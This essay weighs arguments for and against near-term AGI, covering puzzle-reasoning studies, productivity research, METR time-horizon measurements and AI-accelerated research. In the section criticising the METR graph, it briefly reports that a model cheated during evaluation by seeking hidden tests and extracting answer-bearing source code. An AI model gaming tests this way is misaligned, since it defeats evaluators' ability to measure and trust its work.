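Yann LeCun's main objection is that text contains too little information about how the world works. He has compared a language model's training text, roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes, with what a four-year-old has seen. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry perhaps 20 million bytes a second. The child has therefore taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much as the model. For this reason, LeCun wants systems that learn from video to predict what will happen next. If he is right, systems trained mainly on text will plan badly when the consequences of an action are obvious to anyone who has seen them but are rarely written down.

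People who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data and still develop general intelligence, which weakens the comparison. In the spring, ARC Prize found that models identified which action had caused a change on the screen but failed to derive a general rule from it. Astra has since formed such rules. In a version of the test that let it run code, it wrote a program for getting through a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what it observed.

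A maze on a grid is far simpler than a kitchen, so LeCun may still be right about the physical world. This gap matters more for HLMI, which includes physical work, than for AGI.

### Reliability

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said reliability might be the hardest challenge for deep learning, according to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*. If a system gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and nothing corrects its mistakes, it completes *s* steps with probability *p*ˢ. At 99% per step, it will probably fail within a hundred steps.

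Reliability is improving but remains a weakness. METR measured a three-hour time horizon for Mythos at 80% success, and few employers would accept an accountant who gets one task in five wrong. Greater intelligence doesn't automatically fix this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, judged that GPT-6.2 Astra was highly intelligent but had taken "steps back on many forms of usefulness". The formula's weak point is its assumption that nothing corrects mistakes. People make mistakes constantly but get through long projects by checking their work.

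### Apple's puzzle study

The most widely discussed experiment on these limits came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) wanted problems that they could make harder in small steps and that models were less likely to have memorised than standard mathematics tests, so they chose four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

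The team compared reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary versions of the same models. They took 25 samples at each puzzle size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens (word pieces) of output, and checked every move with a simulator. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both fell to zero accuracy on hard ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, though they were well below the token limit. Giving them the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

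Marcus responded in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. The sharpest rebuttal was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. Lawsen argued that long lists of moves run into output limits, and that models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to avoid excessive length. The River Crossing tests with six or more pairs and a three-person boat had no solution, so no model could have passed them. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution instead of asking for the full list of moves, several models succeeded with 15 disks, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

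Lawsen was right about River Crossing, and Apple's revised paper dropped the impossible cases. But the output limit is a poor explanation of the Hanoi results. By Lawsen's own calculation, the models had room for 12 or 13 disks, well beyond the point of collapse. Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found a similar limit of seven or eight disks, even though no model cut its answer short. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled at about eight disks. The same model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, yet had trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where far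 fewer sequences of moves work.

It is harder to judge whether writing a program to solve the puzzle shows understanding. Apple's team compared it to using software in an integration exam, which gives the right answer without showing that the student understands. But a student who *writes* the software has shown some understanding, and most people who understand the Tower of Hanoi would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

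Newer models still show the effect. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles and again found abrupt drops in performance. They argue that genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, while pattern matching would collapse. But the paper also gives the formula for compounding errors, which predicts a collapse even in a system that follows the correct algorithm but occasionally makes a mistake.

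| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of success at 99% per move | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically zero | 2% |

If a model slips once in a hundred moves, its success rate collapses at around eight disks, roughly where the tested models failed. A tenth as many slips would let it handle only about three more disks. So we can't tell from the collapse whether a model lacks the idea or executes it carelessly. Apple's team found that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words, but slips don't have to be random.

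Shojaee and colleagues' better evidence for Marcus's view is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11. They suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. Compounding errors alone can't explain a difference that large, unless the error rate depends on how familiar the puzzle is.

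*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reports a solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh copy of a model and drew answers until one led the others by *k* votes, discarding any that looked malformed. If each answer is correct with probability *p*, errors are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct answer wins with probability *p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ). At 99% accuracy, a lead of three votes would still average about one error over the whole task, while a lead of four would give a 99% chance of finishing without any. Small models without special reasoning training were enough. However, the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a step, and most jobs don't come divided into small steps whose answers a program can compare.

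### The claim that human-like learning is intractable

Experiments can only show what existing systems fail to do. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues offered a mathematical proof that building human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". A problem is intractable if the computation needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, so bigger computers barely help. Iris van Rooij, the lead author, told the Dutch-language magazine Computable that creating human-level AGI is impossible.

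Michael Guerzhoy's reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), sets out the problem behind the proof. An engineer can draw samples from a distribution *D* of situations paired with behaviours, and must find a program *A*, no longer than a given length, that does better than chance:

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a new situation, *B*ₛ is the set of acceptable behaviours in it, *B* is the set of all behaviours, and *n* is the size of the situation's description. The margin ε(*n*) may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some power of 1/*n*. The engineer's method doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of success also stays above a margin of this kind.

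The proof then uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which earlier work had shown to be intractable. The task is to tell from samples whether some short program predicts them perfectly or no short program beats chance. If the engineer had a fast method, anyone could run it on those samples and test the program it produced. If the program beat chance, the samples must be the predictable kind. The fast method would solve an intractable problem, so it can't exist.

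The proof shows that no fast method works for *every* distribution. Human behaviour is one particular distribution with a great deal of structure, and it may be much easier to learn. Guerzhoy's central objection is that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about this distribution. Similarly, as far as anyone knows, solving sudoku becomes intractable as the grids grow without limit, but people routinely solve the ones in newspapers.

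The success of language models also counts against applying the theorem to practice. The program in the theorem only has to do slightly better than chance, and models trained on human text already give acceptable replies far more often than that. This doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, which concerns growth as *n* becomes large, but it suggests that human behaviour is not the worst case, or that the problem becomes intractable only at sizes that don't matter in practice. *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* dismisses near-term systems as "at best decoys". They may indeed not think as people do, but the formal problem counts only behaviour, so a decoy that behaves acceptably would solve it. The proof therefore gives very little support to a low probability of AGI.

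### From present failures to distant AGI

The full sceptical argument usually has four steps: AI systems fail at some task X now; their method cannot do X; no other method will do X soon; so AGI is decades away. Each step after the first follows from the previous one only with an additional premise.

To conclude from a model's failure that its method cannot succeed, sceptics need a reason to blame the method rather than the model's size, its training or the way people use it. Marcus, Sutton and LeCun each propose a mechanism that would limit the method itself, and about three-quarters of respondents to a 2025 survey by the AI association AAAI doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. But one score rose from 0.43% to 99.9% in a few months, so a present failure may not reflect a permanent limit.

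It is also unclear what "this method" includes. Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. By then developers were already adding reinforcement learning on reasoning, and systems now keep notes, run code and write their own search programs. Marcus has long called for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. If such combinations count as language models, it is much harder to show that language models can't do X. Otherwise, they are a different method that already exists, which casts doubt on the third step.

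That third step is the least well supported. It needs evidence about how quickly researchers invent and develop new methods, and a flaw in the current method doesn't provide that evidence. The computer scientist Cal Newport comes closest to asserting this step, writing in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* in September 2026 that "we are many, many key technical innovations away". But he was discussing superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, and gave no date or probability, and no estimate of how long each innovation might take.

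Other critics of language models don't take the step. Marcus said in December 2025 that language models would probably never deliver the promised revolution but that AGI could, and he called them a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). LeCun speaks of AGI as years away. Chollet told Patel in August 2025 that it was around five years away, having previously said ten. Of these critics, only van Rooij says "never", based on the proof about learning from data.

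The history of language models gives some guidance on how quickly a new method could develop, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI published the first GPT model in 2018, when few people expected much of it, and eight years later language models were proving famous conjectures. A successor could develop faster because researchers now have far more computing power and better software, though they have tuned much of that to present methods. But a method that appeared tomorrow and developed at the same pace as language models would reach the level of today's models in 2034, and most of the people quoted here don't think today's models are AGI.

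The last step assumes that AGI needs X, which depends on how AGI is defined, and that lacking X will delay AGI by decades, though the delay might be five years or fifty.

Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that language models can't reach AGI, and 80% sure that if they can't, nothing else will within ten years. The chance of no AGI in ten years is then at least 72% (0.9 × 0.8), which leaves up to 28% for near-term AGI. To lower that to 1% by this argument alone, the sceptic would have to be about 99.5% sure of each premise (0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.99).

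## The argument that AI will change the world slowly

Some sceptics accept that AI is improving quickly and expect this to continue. They doubt that it will transform society within a few years, mostly because they think companies, laws and working habits change much more slowly than AI models do. New test scores and mathematical proofs from AI don't contradict this view, so it has held up better than many claims about what language models can't do.

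Dan Williams calls his version of this argument "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic doubts three linked predictions: that within a few years AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best people at virtually every cognitive task, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. Such a sceptic doesn't dismiss today's systems as fancy auto-complete, predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall, or assume that the human mind relies on something no machine could copy.

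One of Williams's reasons is that the three predictions have a low starting probability. Together they amount to the largest and fastest transformation in human history, and such transformations are rare, so the predictions need unusually strong evidence. Starting beliefs may also explain much of the wider disagreement. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) notes that the two groups remained far apart on AI's economic effects even when they had an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that this has less to do with AI than with what each group already believed.

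Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments leave the direction of change undisputed. In his view, they show at most that AI will speed up its own development less than expected, that the resulting systems will be more uneven and less powerful, and that their effects will be more gradual. He also thinks collective decisions should give heavy weight to the chance that the sceptics are wrong.

Someone can doubt that all three predictions will come true and still think that the first probably will, with AI automating most AI research within a few years. If they give each prediction a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones come true, the chance of all three is only 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

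### Why invention is faster than adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed account of why the last prediction should fail. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet. Although they call AI "normal", they expect it to transform the economy over decades.

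They separate the invention of AI methods, such as large language models, from the development of products that use them, and both from people's decisions to use those products. In July 2026 Narayanan presented a four-stage version at a machine learning conference in Seoul. The pair's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published the talk as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026).

| Stage | What happens | Example from software | What limits the pace |
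|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers make models more capable | Better language models | Computing power; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Applications | Companies turn models into products | Coding agents | Costly mistakes; knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | People start using the products | Programmers move from casual experiments to disciplined use of agents | Time to change habits and learn the risks |
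| Adaptation | Organisations and laws change to suit the technology | Perhaps each team makes its own software | Training, management, regulation |

Chess and driving illustrate the difference between methods and applications. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving let developers collect better data, but this took over two decades because developers couldn't risk many accidents. Medicine has the same problem. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

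Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for adaptation is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric ones and gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers, which took about 40 years. Narayanan expects adaptation to AI to take decades as well, and said in July that it had not really started even in software engineering.

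A few past technologies are a small sample, and AI may spread faster than they did. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that most of these people rarely used AI, which accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and that trying a chatbot costs far less than buying a computer. Both points are fair, but the figures are now more than two years old, and Williams describes AI as perhaps the fastest-growing industry in history.

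The argument that AI will change the world slowly does not depend on AI models being weak. Disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025 moved some people towards the "normal technology" view, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) told them that they might not have understood it. The original essay says that its argument would still apply no matter how fast methods could improve.

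### What AI has done to programmers' output

Programmers took up AI earlier than most professions, so their work is a good place to check these claims. In several early controlled experiments, AI helped developers finish isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster, but in METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers working on open-source projects were 19% slower with AI. That trial tested tools from early 2025, and more recent studies have found large gains in the amount of code people write.

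The most detailed of these followed a single company. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within twelve months. The firm counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that someone normally reviews before they are accepted. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

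Output per developer rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice, but it did not come close to doubling until the tenth month. The release of three stronger models during the study did not clearly increase the gain, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people have to learn how to use a technology before they benefit from it. When the researchers controlled strictly for changes that affected everyone in a given month, the gain was about 1.5 times. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, but old codebases barely benefited.

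The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. The researchers treat the estimated effect as an upper bound for the industry, since the firm was keen on AI and paid for unlimited use. Pull requests are also only a proxy for useful work, especially when management has announced that it is counting them.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what happens to the extra code. It covers more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete a programmer's lines, by 140% with interactive agents as well, and by 180% with autonomous agents too. But according to MIT Sloan, developers started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. App stores received more new apps, but total app use did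 not grow.

The economists' explanation is that human work is the weak link. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula from economics gives a sense of how strong this limit is. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and count equally, output at this elasticity is

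(½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising *A* from 1 to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output by 24%. Raising *A* without limit raises output by only 26%. (The equal weights are an assumption chosen for illustration, though the result is not far from the 30% that Demirer and colleagues observed.)

Narayanan offers a similar explanation. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job to begin with. If AI did that third instantly and the rest took as long as before, the engineer could finish at most 50% more work. He says AI is not reducing either of the job's other parts: deciding what to build, and testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the product.

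The company that He and colleagues studied is partly a counterexample. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled there, and within months of the announcement automated review covered more pull requests than human review did. People increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate of reversals stayed flat, which counts against the possible objection that reviewers had become careless. So at least one part of the work that seemed to need people came to need fewer of them within months rather than decades.

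Estimates of AI's effect on programming as a whole can be much smaller than the 180% figure. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in Science, used a classifier to detect AI-written functions in more than 30 million code contributions. It estimated that AI wrote 29% of the Python functions that American programmers produced, and that AI had raised quarterly output by 3.6%.

### What slow change implies about the date of AGI

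These studies concern how much today's tools add to output, and how soon. They are evidence against the view that an impressive new model will transform the economy within months of its release. They provide much less evidence about when somebody will build AGI, which could happen long before most firms have reorganised around it.

Narayanan said in July that he agreed with one interpretation of the claim that AGI is already here. On this interpretation, existing models are capable enough to transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improve again, because the remaining barriers are outside the laboratory. Someone can therefore accept his whole argument about adoption and still think that AGI, in that sense, has already arrived.

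Translation is his most extreme example of the gap between ability and impact. He says AI came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has remained roughly stable. The 2025 essay, however, listed translators among the few occupations that had already suffered substantial job losses, so the evidence is less settled than he suggests in the talk. If he is right, translators' employment is a poor guide to when AI became good at translation.

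The weak-link explanation similarly implies that modest gains today are about what we should expect whether AGI is three years away or thirty. In the formula above, human effort caps output for as long as people must do part of the work. AGI, by definition, could do nearly all of the cognitive part, so the cap would rise or disappear wherever firms and laws allowed it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and still accepts the evidence about work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their productivity.

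The argument for slow change even weakens one reason for doubting near-term AGI. Williams assigns a low starting probability to a sudden transformation of the world. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AGI would take decades to spread through the economy, its invention would be a much less extraordinary event, and the starting probability need not be so low.

Those who expect slow change can reply that AGI should mean ability outside tests. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the bar exam. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of test takers, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge and is weak evidence of whether a system can practise law. They argue that the easiest tasks to score are the least like professional work, and that the only sure way to find out whether AI can help professionals is to build the product and try it with them. On this view, disappointing results at work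 are direct evidence that AGI has not arrived, even if a system passes every exam.

The reply is right about some obstacles and wrong about others. Reliability is part of ability, but Narayanan's team measured it separately from accuracy, testing whether agents give consistent results, cope with small changes, recognise their own mistakes and fail in recoverable ways. Over about 24 months, accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds every time on 70% of tasks would get the same benchmark score as one that has a 30% chance of failing any task, but the first is useful for those tasks, while the second is hard to trust with anything.

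A brilliant surgeon who moves abroad may wait years for a licence to operate, but the delay isn't evidence that the surgeon lacks ability. One way to sort the obstacles to AI adoption is to ask whether a very capable human newcomer would also face them. Regulation, incompatible computer systems and slow committees would delay the newcomer, so they are not evidence that AI lacks ability. Unwritten knowledge is a mixed case, because the newcomer lacks it on arrival but picks it up within months. If an AI system can't do the same, that counts against calling it AGI.

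A sceptic could go further and reserve the term "AGI" for AI that has already transformed the economy. That would push the date back by decades, but the sceptic would no longer be contradicting someone who expects a laboratory to have the capability by 2029. Narayanan does say that humanlike AI is a very long way off, but for a different reason. He thinks language models seem nowhere close to making the leaps between distant fields that mark great scientific discoveries. He said this before Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and he called his explanations hypotheses that need testing.

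### If AI speeds up its own development

Narayanan says the whole framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This exception is awkward because AI research needs very little diffusion. If a few companies use AI to automate their own laboratories, it doesn't matter how slowly hospitals and law firms change.

He gives several reasons not to worry about it. "Recursive self-improvement" could mean a model that automatically tries many small adjustments and keeps the ones that work, which programs have done for years, or it could mean replacing the worldwide community of AI researchers. AI is better at tasks whose results a computer can check, so he thinks it might soon make models faster and cheaper without making them more creative. Even a superintelligence would have to wait for clinical trials, which often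 take 10 to 15 years, and it couldn't predict next year's weather exactly. These limits are real and would restrict what a superintelligence could do, but they wouldn't prevent a company from building one.

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks this feedback loop is the main point on which he differs from people who expect superintelligence within a few years. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, disagree about a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, the stock of chips and data stays roughly fixed, but AI systems find ways to use it more efficiently, which produces better AI researchers that find further improvements. The loop has to continue through many tenfold gains before it stalls, and might then deliver something like ten years of progress in six months.

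Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that an intelligence explosion will happen. He puts the chance at 10% to 20% over the next three years; Patel's summary puts Erdil's estimate at about 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and expects that limitations such as AI's need for enormous amounts of data would disappear as research accelerated. They agree that the gap between their estimates is not huge, and that society needs a plan in either case.

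Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, much sooner than he used to expect. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a discussion with his then colleague Matthew Barnett, he expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more for AI to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, they disagreed mainly about whether the ability to act independently is a much harder problem than specialised intelligence. In 2025 Erdil told Patel that AGI was about three decades away. The targets are not identical, but he seems to have brought his forecast forward by roughly fifteen years in less than two years. An early check on the new forecast will come in 2027, when he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots to be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

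Erdil's median of 2040 leaves a lot of room for early dates, even though it sounds sceptical beside Kokotajlo's forecast. If an intelligence explosion would bring full automation soon afterwards, his figures imply a 20% chance of full automation by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2040. Spreading the increase evenly over those twelve years gives 40% by the end of 2036, or 37% starting from his lower figure of 10%. If "full automation" includes physical work, his probability for AGI, which needs only cognitive work, should be at least as high.

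## The case that AGI may be near, and how far trends support it

People who expect AGI within a few years rely mainly on trends. Every few months, AI systems become able to complete longer tasks. Customers spend more on them every year, and AI companies now use them to build the next generation of systems. If these trends continued for several more years, AI systems would be doing much of the world's cognitive work.

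Forecasts of AGI used to depend much more on theory. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing the human brain does, projected when developers could afford to train a comparable AI, and got a median of about 2052 for transformative AI. Her answer shifted by decades depending on whether she compared training to one lifetime of learning or to the whole of evolution, so a cautious reader could reasonably ignore it. The newer trends are based on measurements of what AI systems do and what people pay for them. Believers in near-term AGI therefore argue that theirs is now the cautious view, and that anyone who expects a long wait has to explain why the trends will soon break.

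### How METR measures a time horizon

The best known of these trends is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can score. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

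p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here *t* is the length of a task, *p*(*t*) is the agent's chance of completing it, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/β), which is always shorter.

The choice of threshold makes a big difference. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours for 50% success but only 1 hour 10 minutes for 80%. Those two figures imply that β is about 0.6. At 99% success, the same curve would give a horizon of about 20 seconds. (METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, so this figure only illustrates how gently the curve slopes.)

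A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 12 hours, not to how long the AI works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. At a 50% horizon, the AI's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are based on newcomers, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer who had never seen the project could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less.

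### From doubling times to dates

In January METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the 50% horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, so the change of tasks alone cut that figure by almost a fifth.

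If the horizon is now *H* and doubles every *D* days, it will reach a target *T* after *D* × log₂(*T*/*H*) days. The table starts from the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for Mythos in May 2026, and counts a working year as 2,000 hours. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so the same doubling times should roughly apply to both.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | One working month (160 hours) | One working year | Three working years |
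|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | September 2027 | August 2028 | January 2029 |
| 131 days | 7-fold | May 2028 | September 2029 | April 2030 |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | May 2029 | May 2031 | March 2032 |

The projected date for a one-year horizon moves by almost three years depending on which of METR's doubling times we use. Raising the target from one year to three adds only five to ten months.

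A bigger problem is that nobody knows what horizon would amount to AGI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough even for the narrower goal of replacing a company's software engineers. They add that people strongly disagree about whether the trend should curve upwards as AI improves, which can lead to vastly different predictions.

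### Criticisms of the METR graph

Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University's Stern School of Business, thinks METR's graph shouldn't change anyone's mind at all. He says it contains "far too many compounding errors to excuse". Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis examined how METR made the graph and concluded that using it to predict the abilities of future AI is misguided.

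Measurements of the newest models are poor. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. It warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure a time horizon above 16 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Still, even the 12-hour estimate was enough to make a January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year look too cautious.

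Cheating makes the figures even harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated by looking for hidden tests or extracting source code that contained the answer. Its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

Such errors affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertain human times and for people who failed a task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that would shift the dates in the table by only about four to eight months (1.2 doublings). ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave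 the harder tasks to its strongest professionals. That bias might matter more, because it would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong too.

Human time may also be a poor measure of difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid progress in 2024 may have come from crossing this easy stretch. But progress beyond it has also been rapid. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at about an hour and Opus 4.6, a year later, at 12 hours, a doubling roughly every three months.

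Witkin's conclusion is therefore too strong. The graph is good evidence that AI systems are improving rapidly at the kind of task METR tests. Marcus and Davis's objection is stronger, because most work is not like those tasks. METR agrees that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real jobs, which involve other people and goals that a program can't score. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole. In other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

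METR released a new version of the graph in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In the update's title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe AI R&D-relevant model capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the "normal technology" essay, was not surprised by these findings.

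These results fit how developers train models, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The time-horizon trend could also speed up. If AI helps researchers build better models, and those models help more to build the next ones, extrapolating at a constant pace will give dates that are too late.

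The best evidence that this has begun comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing and staff. It took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to the company's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the calculation, which used an index that combines many test scores into one number. METR found that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

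The speed-up is much less obvious from outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a steady pace with one jump, when Mythos appeared. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule out that reading.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, doesn't explain it. But the public version of the assessment leaves out the evidence for this, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) points out in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence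 has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to put it together.

Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. Its record with Anthropic is some reassurance, because it has corrected the company for claiming too much and for disclosing too little. In May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and dismissed Anthropic's staff survey as weak evidence. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

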